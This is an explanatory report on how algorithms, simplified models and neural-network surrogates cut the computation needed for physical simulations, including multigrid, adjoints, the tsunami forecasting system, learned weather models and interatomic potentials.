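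1. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes after T reads is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. Robert Beals and colleagues proved this in 1998.
2. Unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, changing at least one of the bits has a noticeable effect on it. This is the new theorem. Earlier results for general polynomials allowed the effect to shrink exponentially with the degree.
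3. An ordinary algorithm can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat until what remains is nearly constant. It then knows roughly how likely the quantum algorithm is to answer yes.

The ordinary algorithm needs at most (4T)^8/(ε^14 δ^8) reads to estimate that probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. For T = 10 quantum reads, with ε and δ both 0.1, the bound is about 10^35 reads. The theorem therefore rules out an exponential quantum advantage on these problems, but the bound is too loose to rule out a very large practical one.

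A quantum computer can still need exponentially fewer reads than a classical computer when the input has special structure. Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, finds the period of a sequence that is certain to repeat, and hardly any random sequence does. The limit also applies only to yes-or-no questions. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that the corresponding claim for search problems is false, because Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer reads.

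Aaronson (2026) emphasises in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem has no effect on quantum simulations of physics and chemistry. Classical and quantum computers can both read the list of nuclei and electrons almost at once. A quantum computer may have an advantage in storing and updating the electrons' joint state, but counting reads of the input does not measure that work.

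### Computational irreducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a more sweeping argument that AI cannot predict everything. He treats every physical process as a computation. His Principle of Computational Equivalence implies that a computer or mind trying to predict a process is at most as sophisticated as the process itself. In general, the predictor therefore can't skip to the outcome and has to work through the steps. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

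He illustrates it with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a simple rule. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, then tested it on continuing new patterns. It predicted the simple regions correctly but usually missed the details of the complicated ones. One network failed to find a shortcut, but a better one might succeed. For a particular automaton, Rule 110, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that even a huge number of processors cannot make prediction dramatically faster, unless a standard conjecture about parallel computing is wrong.

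Wolfram's principle is not a theorem about any particular engineering problem. It specifies neither an exponent for how computation grows nor a permitted error, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether a simulation needs a thousand operations or 10^30. Even if a process has no shortcut, an AI system can simulate it step by step, which takes little computation for many processes.

Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, features that take much less work to predict, and says science mostly concentrates on these. The copper bar from the first section contains about 3 × 10^25 moving atoms. Following each one would be hopeless, but nine temperatures were enough for a rough forecast. To find out whether the lift of a wing near stall has a comparable shortcut, engineers have to study that particular problem.

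## Algorithms and simplified models that lower the cost

Engineers who study a particular problem closely can often find a way to solve it with less work. Some methods do less arithmetic or store fewer numbers at each grid point. This lowers the prefactor, the constant that multiplies the whole cost, so the cost falls by about the same factor on every grid. Other methods lower the exponent that sets how fast the cost grows with resolution, so they help more as the grid gets finer. Others replace the problem with a smaller one that answers the same question.

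### From elimination to multigrid

Poisson's equation is the standard test for solvers. It gives, for example, the steady temperatures in a copper block with a heater inside. On a grid, each temperature equals the average of its six neighbours plus a term for any heat released at that point. Implicit methods for diffusion solve a similar equation at every time step, as do many flow simulations, which use it to find the pressure.

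With n points along each edge, the block has n³ unknown temperatures and n³ equations. If the computer numbers the points layer by layer, each equation links only unknowns whose numbers differ by at most about n². Eliminating one unknown therefore changes about n² × n² = n⁴ coefficients, and eliminating all n³ unknowns takes about n⁷ operations.

Keyes (2008), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, lists the methods that replaced elimination. The last column below sets every constant to 1.

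| Year | Method | Memory | Operations | Operations at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Elimination, banded storage | n⁵ | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| 1950 | Over-relaxation | n³ | n⁴ log n | 100 million |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n³ | n^3.5 log n | 13 million |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | n³ | 262,144 |

The newer methods all start from a guess and improve it. The simplest way is to sweep through the grid, moving each temperature most of the way towards the value its neighbours imply. On a grid with 64 cells along each edge, about seven sweeps cut the roughest errors tenfold, because moving a point that is too hot towards neighbours that are too cold quickly reduces its error. An error that varies smoothly across the whole block takes about 2,200 sweeps to shrink by the same factor, because neighbouring points are wrong by nearly the same amount and each sweep barely changes them.

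Multigrid fixes the smooth errors on coarser grids. After a few sweeps, the program passes the remaining error to a grid with twice the spacing, where the error spans half as many cells and so looks rougher. It repeats this until the grid has only a few points, solves the problem there and carries the corrections back up. In three dimensions, each coarser grid has an eighth as many points as the last, so together they add only a seventh to the work of a sweep. Multigrid works less well for some equations, such as those for high-frequency waves, which the coarse grids can't represent.

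At n = 64, going from n⁷ to n³ cuts operations by a factor of 64⁴, or about 17 million. A calculation that took six months would take one second. Keyes points out that hardware doubling in speed every 18 months would have gained the same factor over the same 36 years. Real machines improved a little more slowly. ENIAC, completed in 1945, could do about 400 multiplications per second, and the Cray-1 of 1976 reached 160 million operations per second, a gain of about 400,000 in three decades. The gain from algorithms grows with the grid, from about 65,000 at n = 16 to a trillion at n = 1,000.

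Gains in working programs are usually much smaller, because their developers had already stopped using the worst methods. NIMROD, a fusion code, spent more than 90% of its time solving linear equations. Keyes reports that a better elimination solver made two-dimensional tests 100 times faster, but three-dimensional production runs only about five times faster. According to *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a report for the US Department of Energy, NIMROD's lead developer compared the gain to three to five years of hardware progress. An early version of the solver had existed for years, but the NIMROD team hadn't heard of it. An AI system that knew the literature could have found this speedup without inventing a new method.

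### The linear floor

A solver that outputs all n³ temperatures needs a number of operations that grows at least as fast as n³. Brown University's comparison of solvers for the two-dimensional problem lists multigrid as already growing at the corresponding minimum rate, so neither people nor AI can lower its exponent further.

When a solver's cost grows almost linearly with the number of unknowns, the constant factor can still improve. Rüde (2025), in *Efficient Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, argues that this factor then becomes the critical quantity. Achi Brandt, who did much to develop multigrid, set a target of solving a problem with about ten times the work of checking the answer once. For Poisson's equation, that is on the order of 100 operations per unknown. Any solver needs at least one operation per unknown, so even a perfect one could be at most about 100 times faster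 than a solver that meets Brandt's target.

Implicit diffusion methods also need a solver like multigrid in three dimensions to keep their advantage over explicit ones. Reducing computation further requires fewer unknowns or fewer simulations.

### Using fewer unknowns

**Adaptive grids** put small cells only where the solution changes sharply, and move them as those regions move. Keyes credits them with a 10,000-fold speed-up in a simulation of a turbulent flame, whose chemical reactions happen in a thin sheet. The speed-up depends on what fraction of the volume needs small cells. If they fill 1% of it, the program does at least 1% of the work of a uniform fine grid, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 100.

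This limit matters for a plan Keyes presented for simulating ITER, the international fusion reactor. The plan needed a trillion-fold improvement in ten years, with a factor of 1,000 from hardware and a billion from software. The software gain included a factor of 10,000 from adaptive grids, because less than 1% of the reactor's volume needed the finest cells. For a gain that large, the share would have to be about 0.01%. Adaptive grids also help very little when small eddies fill the whole flow.

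**Sparse grids**, which go back to Sergei Smolyak's work in 1963, reduce the number of points in problems with many variables. They leave out points that only add fine detail in several variables at once. In six dimensions, a full grid with 127 interior points per axis has about 4 trillion points, while the sparse grid has 40,193. The sparse grid is nearly as accurate if the function changes gently when several variables change together. It misses a sharp ridge running diagonally between the axes, which violates this condition.

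**Tensor methods** write a function of many variables as a sum of products of one-variable functions. With 100 points per axis, six variables and ten products, storing the function takes 6,000 numbers instead of 10^12. Batley, Kichline and Saha (2026), in *Separable Neural Architectures as Physical World Models*, used this form to model a laser melting metal powder, a problem with seven variables. They solved the equations once for all combinations of the variables, after which a laptop evaluated a million combinations in 102 seconds. They report a 150,000-fold speed-up over running a full simulation on a graphics processor for each combination. Few engineers would run a million full simulations, so this comparison favors the new method.

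Tensor networks link the one-variable pieces in a chain or a similar pattern, so they can represent more complicated functions. In 2025 Nikita Gourianov, Peyman Givi, Dieter Jaksch and Stephen Pope used one to study reacting chemicals mixed by turbulence. They calculated the probability of each combination of two chemical concentrations at each place and time, rather than following each eddy. These probabilities vary much more smoothly than the flow, but they depend on five variables plus time. Compared with a standard grid method, the network needed about a million times less memory and 1,000 times less computation, and it ran on a single processor core. The calculation still relied on a model of how turbulence mixes the chemicals, so any error in that model would remain in the results.

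All tensor methods need the number of products, called the rank, to stay small. A sharp diagonal ridge on a grid with 100 points per axis needs a rank of about 100 for just two variables, so tensor methods can fail on the same functions as sparse grids. Rotating the axes to line up with the ridge can solve this if someone knows where the ridge is.

**Reduced-order models** approximate a full simulation by combining a small number of patterns. An engineer runs the full simulation under several conditions, saves snapshots and extracts the r patterns that best reproduce them. Later runs compute only how much of each pattern to use. Batley and colleagues estimate that evaluating such a model takes about r³ operations, or 8,000 for 20 patterns, however many points the original grid had. But they also note that the initial runs can require a lot of computation and may not cover every condition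 of interest. The method works well for heat, which spreads into smooth shapes, but badly for waves. A pulse one cell wide that crosses 1,000 cells needs about 1,000 patterns, because each position requires its own.

### Gradients from one extra solve

Designers save simulations with adjoint methods, which show how a result would change if any of the inputs changed. Suppose a simulation solves the linear equations Au = b, where b depends on the design, and the result of interest is a weighted sum of the unknowns, gᵀu. Changing one design feature changes b by some amount δb, and finding the effect directly means solving the equations again for each feature. The adjoint method instead solves

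Aᵀλ = g

once. The effect of any change is then λᵀδb, which takes only a multiplication and a sum. If the feature also changes A, the formula gains one more term but needs no further solve. The wing with 20 features described earlier therefore needs only two solves, and so would a wing with 1,000.

The adjoint method's saving depends on needing gradients for only a few results. A designer who wants gradients for lift, drag and 50 local temperatures needs 52 adjoint solves. The adjoint of a simulation that changes over time also runs backwards in time, so the computer has to store the whole forward run or recompute parts of it.

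Adjoints fail more seriously when the simulated flow is chaotic. According to an abstract in *Sample records for large-scale computer simulation*, conventional adjoints give enormous, unusable gradients for simulations that resolve turbulent eddies, because a tiny change in the wing eventually changes every eddy. Least-squares shadowing avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of computation even for fairly small simulations. Adjoints therefore work best with averaged simulations, which have trouble predicting stall.

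### Changing the equations: 33 rocket engines

SpaceX's Super Heavy booster has 33 engines, and their exhaust plumes can drive hot gas back against the base of the rocket. Earlier simulations of interacting plumes covered at most seven engines, with about 10 million grid points. In *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*, Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated all 33 engines, with exhaust at ten times the speed of sound, and ran their program on grids of up to 200 trillion points.

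The main difficulty was shock waves, which are far too thin for any practical grid to resolve. The formula-switching methods described earlier have to look for shocks at every cell, which takes extra arithmetic and memory. Wilfong and colleagues changed the equations instead, using a method that Ruijia Cao and Florian Schäfer had developed. It adds an extra pressure, Σ, to the ordinary gas pressure. In one dimension, Σ satisfies

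Σ/ρ − α ∂/∂x(ρ⁻¹ ∂Σ/∂x) = 2α (∂u/∂x)²

where ρ is the density, u is the velocity and α sets the strength of the effect. Σ is large where the velocity changes sharply, and it keeps faster gas from overtaking the slower gas ahead. The shock then becomes a continuous profile with a width proportional to √α. The team made √α proportional to the grid spacing, so a shock always covers a few cells and the program can use the same simple formulas everywhere.

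The equation for Σ resembles Poisson's equation, but its first term limits each point's influence to a few cells. This leaves no long, smooth errors to remove, so the program needs at most five simple sweeps and no multigrid.

The team compared the new method with an optimised conventional one in the same program. On NVIDIA's GH200 superchip, the time per cell per step fell from 16.89 nanoseconds to 3.83, and speed-ups on the other processors ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 times. Memory use fell 25-fold, mostly because the program could add up each contribution immediately instead of storing intermediate results. The new method also works with 16-bit storage, while the conventional one became unstable even with 32-bit numbers.

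None of this changes the exponent that relates computation to resolution. Fitting 25 times as many points in the same memory allows a grid 2.9 times finer in each direction, but simulating the same period then takes 73 times as many cell updates. Even if each update is four times faster, the run takes about 18 times as long.

The 200-trillion-point run tested how well the program used all of Frontier. The 33-engine simulation pictured in the paper had 3.3 trillion cells and took 16 hours on about 9,200 superchips of another machine, Alps. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Fluid flow simulation on Frontier earns Gordon Bell finalist selection* attributes 200 trillion points to the 33-engine simulation, but slides by the project's leader, Bryngelson, in *CFD at 1 quadrillion degrees of freedom via unified memory*, list that figure as a scaling result. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's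 *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* (2025) mentions an 80-fold speed-up, which does not appear in the paper.

The new equations also produced a false spike in the gas's internal energy after two shocks collided, as *Hamiltonian Information Geometric Regularization of the Compressible Euler Equations* (2025) shows. The spike was larger on a grid of 250 points than on one of 1,000, and some conventional methods produce one too. This error could matter for a rocket, where many shocks interact and the engineer wants to know how hot the base gets. Taylor, Spiteri and Gaudreault (2026), in *Thermodynamically Constrained Information Geometric Regularization for Compressible Flows*, propose a correction that reduces the error. It adds an equation to solve, and they have tested it only in one and two dimensions.

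*Shock solutions for the one-dimensional information geometric regularization of compressible flow* (Barham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single smoothed shock in one dimension approaches the correct shock as α shrinks to zero.

### Computing before the event: the Cascadia tsunami system

The Cascadia subduction zone, a fault about 1,000 km long off the west coast of North America, could produce a tsunami that reaches land in under ten minutes. A warning system would have to use pressure readings to work out how the seafloor moved, then predict the waves. Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, built one that does both in a fraction of a second. The work won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing (UT Austin, 2025).

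The system estimates the seafloor's speed at 2.4 million places in each of 420 seconds, or about a billion unknowns. It has only 252,000 readings, one per second from each of 600 sensors. Many motions fit these readings, so the system calculates the most probable one and the uncertainty around it.

The standard method improves a guess in steps, each of which needs one simulation forwards and one adjoint simulation backwards. Together, the two simulations take 104 minutes on 512 GPUs. Henneking and colleagues expected the method to need about 250,000 steps, which would take 50 years.

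Their shortcut relies on two properties of the equations. The equations are linear, so the effects of separate seafloor movements add up. They also don't change with time, so delaying a movement by a minute delays its effects by a minute. A single adjoint simulation therefore shows how movements anywhere on the seafloor affect a given sensor at every moment. The team needed one simulation for each of the 600 sensors and each of the 21 forecast locations. These 621 simulations took 538 hours. Using Fourier transforms to combine the stored results then cut one 104-minute step to 0.024 seconds, with no loss of accuracy.

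When an earthquake happens, the system finds the seafloor motion in under 0.2 seconds on the same 512 processors. One processor can compute just the 21 wave forecasts in less than a millisecond. Henneking and colleagues report a ten-billion-fold speed-up, which is right for the time between earthquake and warning. If preparation is included, the computing time for a single earthquake falls about 800-fold, from 50 years to a little over three weeks.

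Reduced-order models would not have worked here, because sound waves in the ocean can't be represented by combining a few patterns. The team's own method would fail for turbulent flow, where the combined effect of several causes is not the sum of their separate effects. Its equations also can't describe how a wave breaks and floods the land.

The tests used simulated earthquakes and hypothetical sensors. In *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting in Cascadia from sparse offshore pressure observations*, Henneking, Kutschera and colleagues (2026) reduced the network to 175 sensors, about the size of one Japan already has. The forecast errors were 22.1% for an earthquake along the whole fault and 19.6% for one along part of it, and a laptop could produce the forecasts in under a second. But the Oden Institute's *Stefan Henneking on the Gordon Bell Prize* (2026) says Cascadia still lacks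 the seafloor instruments to use the system. The team is developing a version for the Japan Trench.

### Savings found by AI systems

AI systems have found many ways to lower prefactors. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version and builds on the best. It sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models by an average of 23% compared with settings chosen by experts, which cut total training time by 1%.

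AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. When the new method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the number of multiplications grows as the number of rows to the power 2.792, rather than 2.807. For matrices with 4,096 rows, it saves about 12% of the multiplications, ignoring any extra additions.

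AlgoTune, a 2025 benchmark, measures how much language models can speed up about 150 numerical programs, including equation solvers. Its AI agent made them 1.72 times faster on average than reference versions built on standard software libraries. The gains came mostly from better coding and a better choice of existing routines, and AlgoTune found no new algorithms among them. The models tested were much weaker than those available in late 2026.

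OpenAI's matrix-multiplication result from the previous section lowered the best proven exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25. The methods that reached 2.371 were far too slow to use in practice. If the new method runs efficiently on real machines, the computation needed for simple versions of density functional theory could grow with the number of electrons, N, as N^2.25 instead of N³. Ten times as many electrons would then take about 180 times the computation instead of 1,000. No one has yet published a measured speed-up for a simulation that uses the new method.

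For Poisson's equation on a three-dimensional grid, the result would speed up elimination, but multigrid would still be faster. The best orderings of the unknowns already reduce elimination from n⁷ to n⁶ operations, and faster matrix multiplication could reduce this to n^4.5, still well above multigrid's n³. The result would not speed up an explicit flow simulation, which multiplies no large matrices.

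## Neural networks trained to replace a simulation

A surrogate model is an approximation, often a neural network, that replaces a simulation and takes less computation to run. To make one, engineers run the simulation many times or collect measurements, then adjust the network until its outputs match these examples. Some surrogates predict a system's state a short time ahead, and feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a longer forecast. Others predict a result directly from a design, such as a wing's lift from its shape.

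The copper bar shows the idea without a network. On the 10 cm grid, each of the nine temperatures after an hour is a weighted sum of the nine starting temperatures, plus a constant for the fixed ends. Ten suitably chosen simulation runs, with nine results each, determine all 90 coefficients. The simulation takes 144 steps and 6,480 operations to cover the hour, while the fitted formula gives the same answer in 162 operations. The formula would be slower for a 75-second forecast, because the simulation needs only 135 operations for that.

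Most systems are not linear like the bar, so their surrogates need many more examples and give only approximate answers. Much of the speed still comes from taking longer steps. The main European weather model takes 450-second steps on a 9 km grid, while most learned weather models take six-hour steps, so they need 40 steps for a ten-day forecast instead of 1,920. The time-step limit described earlier applies to methods that use only neighbouring points. A network can use data from much further away, and it must, because a jet stream of 50 metres per second carries air about 1,000 km in six hours. A network can also run on a coarser grid than the simulation that produced its examples, since those examples already include the effects of the finer detail.

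### The break-even rule

The rest of the speed comes from computing done in advance. A surrogate saves computation overall only after enough queries to pay for its data and training:

number of queries = (data cost + training cost) / (cost of a simulation − cost of a query)

Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 simulations to train a surrogate, training takes as much computing as 200 more, and each query takes a thousandth of a simulation. The surrogate breaks even after about 1,200 queries (1,200/0.999). If each query took a tenth of a simulation, it would break even after 1,333, so faster queries hardly change the break-even point and matter only for heavy use. The surrogate reduces total computing by a factor of about 10 after 12,000 queries and 500 after 1.2 million. With further use, the factor approaches 1,000 but never reaches it.

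The rule assumes that it is feasible to run the training simulations. A direct simulation of two seconds of an airliner's flight would take about 160 years, so nobody can run 1,000 of them. Engineers can instead train a surrogate on simulations that need less computing, but it then inherits their errors. A network trained on the 1,800 wall-modelled simulations of an airliner described earlier would at best reproduce wall-modelled predictions at a wind-tunnel Reynolds number. Engineers can also run detailed simulations of small pieces of the flow and train a subgrid model on them.

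The more features a design has, the smaller the share of possible designs that the training runs cover. With 20 features, there are about a million combinations of just the highest and lowest values, so 1,000 runs cover about a thousandth of them. The surrogate can still work if performance varies smoothly or depends mainly on a few combinations of features. However, a search for the best design tends to select designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. If a million designs perform equally well and the surrogate's errors scatter randomly by about 1%, the best-looking one will seem nearly 5% better than the rest. Engineers therefore have to simulate the most promising designs, add the results to the training data and search again, which increases the number of simulations needed.

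### Weather forecasts

Weather is the best test of surrogates because forecasters can check them against the actual weather every day, and because the surrogates compete with physics-based models developed over decades. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Developers don't have to pay for these data, which makes break-even much easier to reach.

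The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a neural network called AIFS alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reported that this version was over ten times faster than the physics-based ensemble, used about 1,000 times less energy, and was up to 20% more accurate.

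Much of the energy saving comes from using a smaller grid. The network's grid points are 31 km apart instead of 9 km, which would cut a physics-based model's computation about 40-fold by the cube rule used earlier. The network also tracks 13 levels of the atmosphere instead of 137, which would cut computation by roughly another factor of ten. A physics-based model on the same grid would also use several hundred times less energy, but its forecasts would be much worse than the network's.

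Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the network's errors were typically 5–15% lower than the physics-based model's for forecasts a few days or more ahead. Its rain forecasts were as good as physics-based forecasts made half a day to a day later. It predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based model but underestimated their strength.

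Google's latest model, which it runs operationally, produces hourly forecasts of surface weather on a finer grid of 0.1°, or about 11 km, although most of the upper atmosphere stays at 0.25° (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*). Over six weeks in July and August 2026, its upper-air errors in the first week of the forecast were about 10% lower than those of the newest AIFS ensemble. For rain, the gain depends on which measurements are treated as the truth. Its short-range error was up to 60% lower than that of earlier global models when measured against a satellite product that was also one of its training targets, but only up to 10% lower against rain gauges. Rasp and colleagues did not test it on extreme rainfall.

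These models still depend on physics-based ones for their starting data, called the analysis. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model, which changed the analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report that the existing AIFS's surface temperature errors then grew by up to 20%. ECMWF retrained the network with five months of data from the new system, which reversed most of the loss in accuracy. But Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, still found Arctic temperature errors 30% larger than before the upgrade when they measured each version against its own analysis.

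### Extremes and unseen conditions

A coarse grid can smooth out the most damaging weather. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Sample forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based and neural-network ensembles both underestimated the peak, and the neural network's seemed to fall further short. ECMWF names the network's coarser grid as a likely reason.

Measurements can sometimes make up for low resolution. Google trained WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather data and a database of past tropical cyclones. Its grid is far too coarse to show a storm's core, yet *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that its forecasts of track, strength and size are as accurate as those leading operational models make a day or more closer to the event. A team at the University at Albany independently tested it on 385 cyclones. According to 商傳媒's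 *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), it beat the official US hurricane model in forecasts one to five days ahead, but it tended to underestimate how strong storms could get, and the range of outcomes it predicted was too narrow.

Researchers disagreed during 2026 about whether networks can predict weather more extreme than anything in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast consistently beat several leading networks on record-breaking weather. The networks they tested give a single forecast and were trained to minimize average squared error, which is lowest when a network predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 32 °C or 40 °C, such a network predicts 36 °C. If the existing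 record is 38 °C, the network doesn't forecast a new one, even if it has the odds right.

Networks that produce ensembles don't have this problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, one of the two networks, the figure was 9–17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

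In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles on the same year and found that the ensembles' advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind as records were broken by wider margins. They used a 1.5° grid (about 170 km) for all comparisons, so their test provides little information about local gusts.

A record broken by a few degrees is still fairly close to the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a harder test, in which a network trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the highest category. A network may still be able to forecast an event that is unprecedented in one region if similar events have happened elsewhere. Dubai's rainfall in April 2024 was about twice the highest in the training data for that region, but *Predicting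 regional gray swans via translocation* found that GraphCast, a Google network, forecast it eight days ahead. The study attributes this to comparable storms in other regions, and found no sign that the network had extrapolated from weaker ones.

A warmer climate has no such precedent anywhere on Earth. *AI and climate modeling update* (Schmidt, 2026) describes a comparison in which researchers raised the temperature of the whole ocean by the same amount. The networks gave very different and mostly unreliable responses. Schmidt explains that they learn correlations, such as the tendency of tomorrow's weather to resemble today's, and keep applying them when the cause has changed. Training on simulations with random, sudden changes in ocean temperature might help, but physics-based models would have to produce those simulations first. None of these networks yet responds to carbon dioxide, so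 they cannot replace climate models.

### How learned weather models improve with scale

A network becomes more accurate with more training, much as a simulation does with a finer grid. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five network designs at different sizes on ERA5 weather data, using more than 430,000 GPU-hours. The average squared error of a six-hour forecast fell as D^−β, where D is the amount of data processed during training.

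| Model | β | Reduction in squared error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 3.2 times | 3.9 times |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 2.9 times | 4.5 times |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 2.7 times | 5.0 times |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 2.3 times | 6.9 times |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 2.2 times | 7.7 times |

The typical error in degrees or metres per second is the square root of this quantity, so halving the typical error takes 15 times as much data for Aurora and 59 times as much for SFNO. D includes repeated data, so training a network twice on the same year of weather counts as two years. The formula sets no lower limit on the error, so it can't hold indefinitely for a chaotic atmosphere, as a later section explains.

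All five designs used the same 0.25° grid, about 28 km. The exponents therefore don't show how much computation a finer grid would take.

In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) tested how far such trends continue. They trained one simple design with up to 457 million parameters, again at 0.25°. To avoid starting afresh for every computing budget, they trained each network continuously, saved branches along the way, and finished each branch with a short period of progressively smaller adjustments. The error fell predictably up to 6 × 10^19 operations. The best use of ten times more computing was a network 3.8 times larger that processed 2.7 times more data. A network with 204 million parameters matched GraphCast after about six hours on 32 GPUs, using roughly a seventeenth of the operations.

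Subramanian and colleagues then projected the trend to 5 and 37.5 times as much computing and trained a network at each level. Both networks stopped improving before they reached the predicted error. The larger one had gone through the training data about 14 times, and they think the most likely cause is overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Measures against overfitting narrowed the gap between its errors on training data and new data but did not restore the trend. More computing can't add to the data in ERA5, which has only about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022, each closely resembling the one before.

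Data are even scarcer on finer grids. Han, Guo and colleagues (2024) built *FengWu-GHR*, the first neural network to forecast global weather at 0.09°, about 9 km. ECMWF's analyses at that resolution go back only to 2016, so they trained first on four decades of coarser data, then added small modules to learn the fine detail. Google's WeatherNext 3 uses a similar progression.

A network's computation should grow more slowly with resolution than a physics-based model's. Halving the horizontal spacing quadruples the number of grid points. If the network can keep its six-hour step and each point depends on a fixed number of others, its work also quadruples, while the work of an explicit physics-based model grows eightfold. But if every patch of the grid interacts with every other, the network's work grows 16-fold. Han and colleagues avoided this by splitting the fine grid into interleaved coarse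 ones.

No long global weather record exists at a resolution of about a kilometre, so the training data would have to come from simulations. At the speed reported for ICON on JUPITER, simulating 30 years of weather at 1.25 km would take about 75 days on most of that machine. One group could run the simulation once and share the data with everyone, but a network trained on it would also learn ICON's errors.

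### Learned subgrid models

A network can also replace only the subgrid model, while the solver computes the larger motions from the equations. This should make the simulation more reliable in new conditions, because the equations still enforce rules such as the conservation of mass.

The earlier correction that halved an averaged simulation's error in maximum lift is of this kind. Engineers usually make such corrections by adjusting a term in the turbulence model, point by point, until the simulation matches better data. They then fit a formula that predicts the adjustment from the local flow. The formula may fail in flows unlike those in the data.

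Learned subgrid models can also make a simulation unstable. Lara Benitez and colleagues explain that a model can conserve mass and momentum exactly and still add energy to the flow, which viscosity never does. They therefore trained a small network to set the damping at each point so that the model matched fine-grid data and obeyed the second law of thermodynamics. Simulations of two-dimensional turbulence using it stayed stable for thousands of steps at a Reynolds number of 100,000, on grids as coarse as 16 × 16, where they could be more stable than the conventional solver that had produced the training data. But a stable simulation isn't necessarily accurate, since too much damping also keeps it stable while removing real eddies.

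Progress in climate models has been slower than many expected. NeuralGCM, which Google published in 2024, combines a conventional solver for large-scale winds with a neural network for smaller-scale processes. It forecasts weather well but does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. Schmidt reports that most models of this type are still experimental. Learned components crash or produce nonsensical results more often than the formulas they replace, and connecting them to decades-old Fortran code is difficult.

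### Foundation models for physical equations

A foundation model is a large network trained on many kinds of problems, which users then adapt to their own with a few extra examples. Walrus, released in 2025, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 19 kinds of simulation, from exploding stars to sound waves. The main benefit would be that each new problem needs fewer training simulations, so the surrogate breaks even sooner. Poseidon, a similar model from 2024, typically needed about 20 simulations of a new problem to reach the accuracy that a standard network reached with 1,024. If the earlier example needed 20 training simulations instead of 1,000, and training still took the equivalent of 200 simulations, the surrogate would break even after about 220 queries.

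That would make surrogates worthwhile for many smaller projects. But Lara Benitez and colleagues note that these models train on simulations with much of the fine detail removed and have no built-in way to recover its effects. Their long forecasts can drift or become unstable for the same reason as those of other coarse-grid networks.

### Forces between atoms

Surrogates have changed chemistry and materials science more than most fields. Simulating moving atoms requires the force on each atom at every time step, which is usually about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) long. Density functional theory (DFT) can supply these forces, but its computation grows as the cube of the number of electrons. A learned model instead computes the total energy as a sum of one contribution per atom, each depending only on neighbours within several ångströms. The forces follow from how this energy changes as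 the atoms move. The model's computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms, so going from 100 atoms to 10,000 takes 100 times as much, compared with a million times as much for DFT.

In 2020 a team led by Weile Jia and Linfeng Zhang used such a model to simulate more than 100 million atoms on the Summit supercomputer, at a rate of over a nanosecond of simulated time per day. DFT could not have handled a system near that size.

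The break-even rule favours these models because a single simulation queries them so many times. Open Molecules 2025, a training set from Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, contains over 100 million DFT calculations, which took about 6 billion core-hours. A model trained on it breaks even after replacing about 100 million similar calculations. A one-nanosecond simulation takes a million steps, each replacing one calculation, so the model breaks even after about 100 such simulations.

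At best, the model is as accurate as the DFT calculations it learned from. M3GNet, an early model that covered 89 elements, had an average energy error of 0.035 eV per atom relative to DFT. Competing crystal structures often differ in energy by less than that. Later models trained on far more data have smaller errors.

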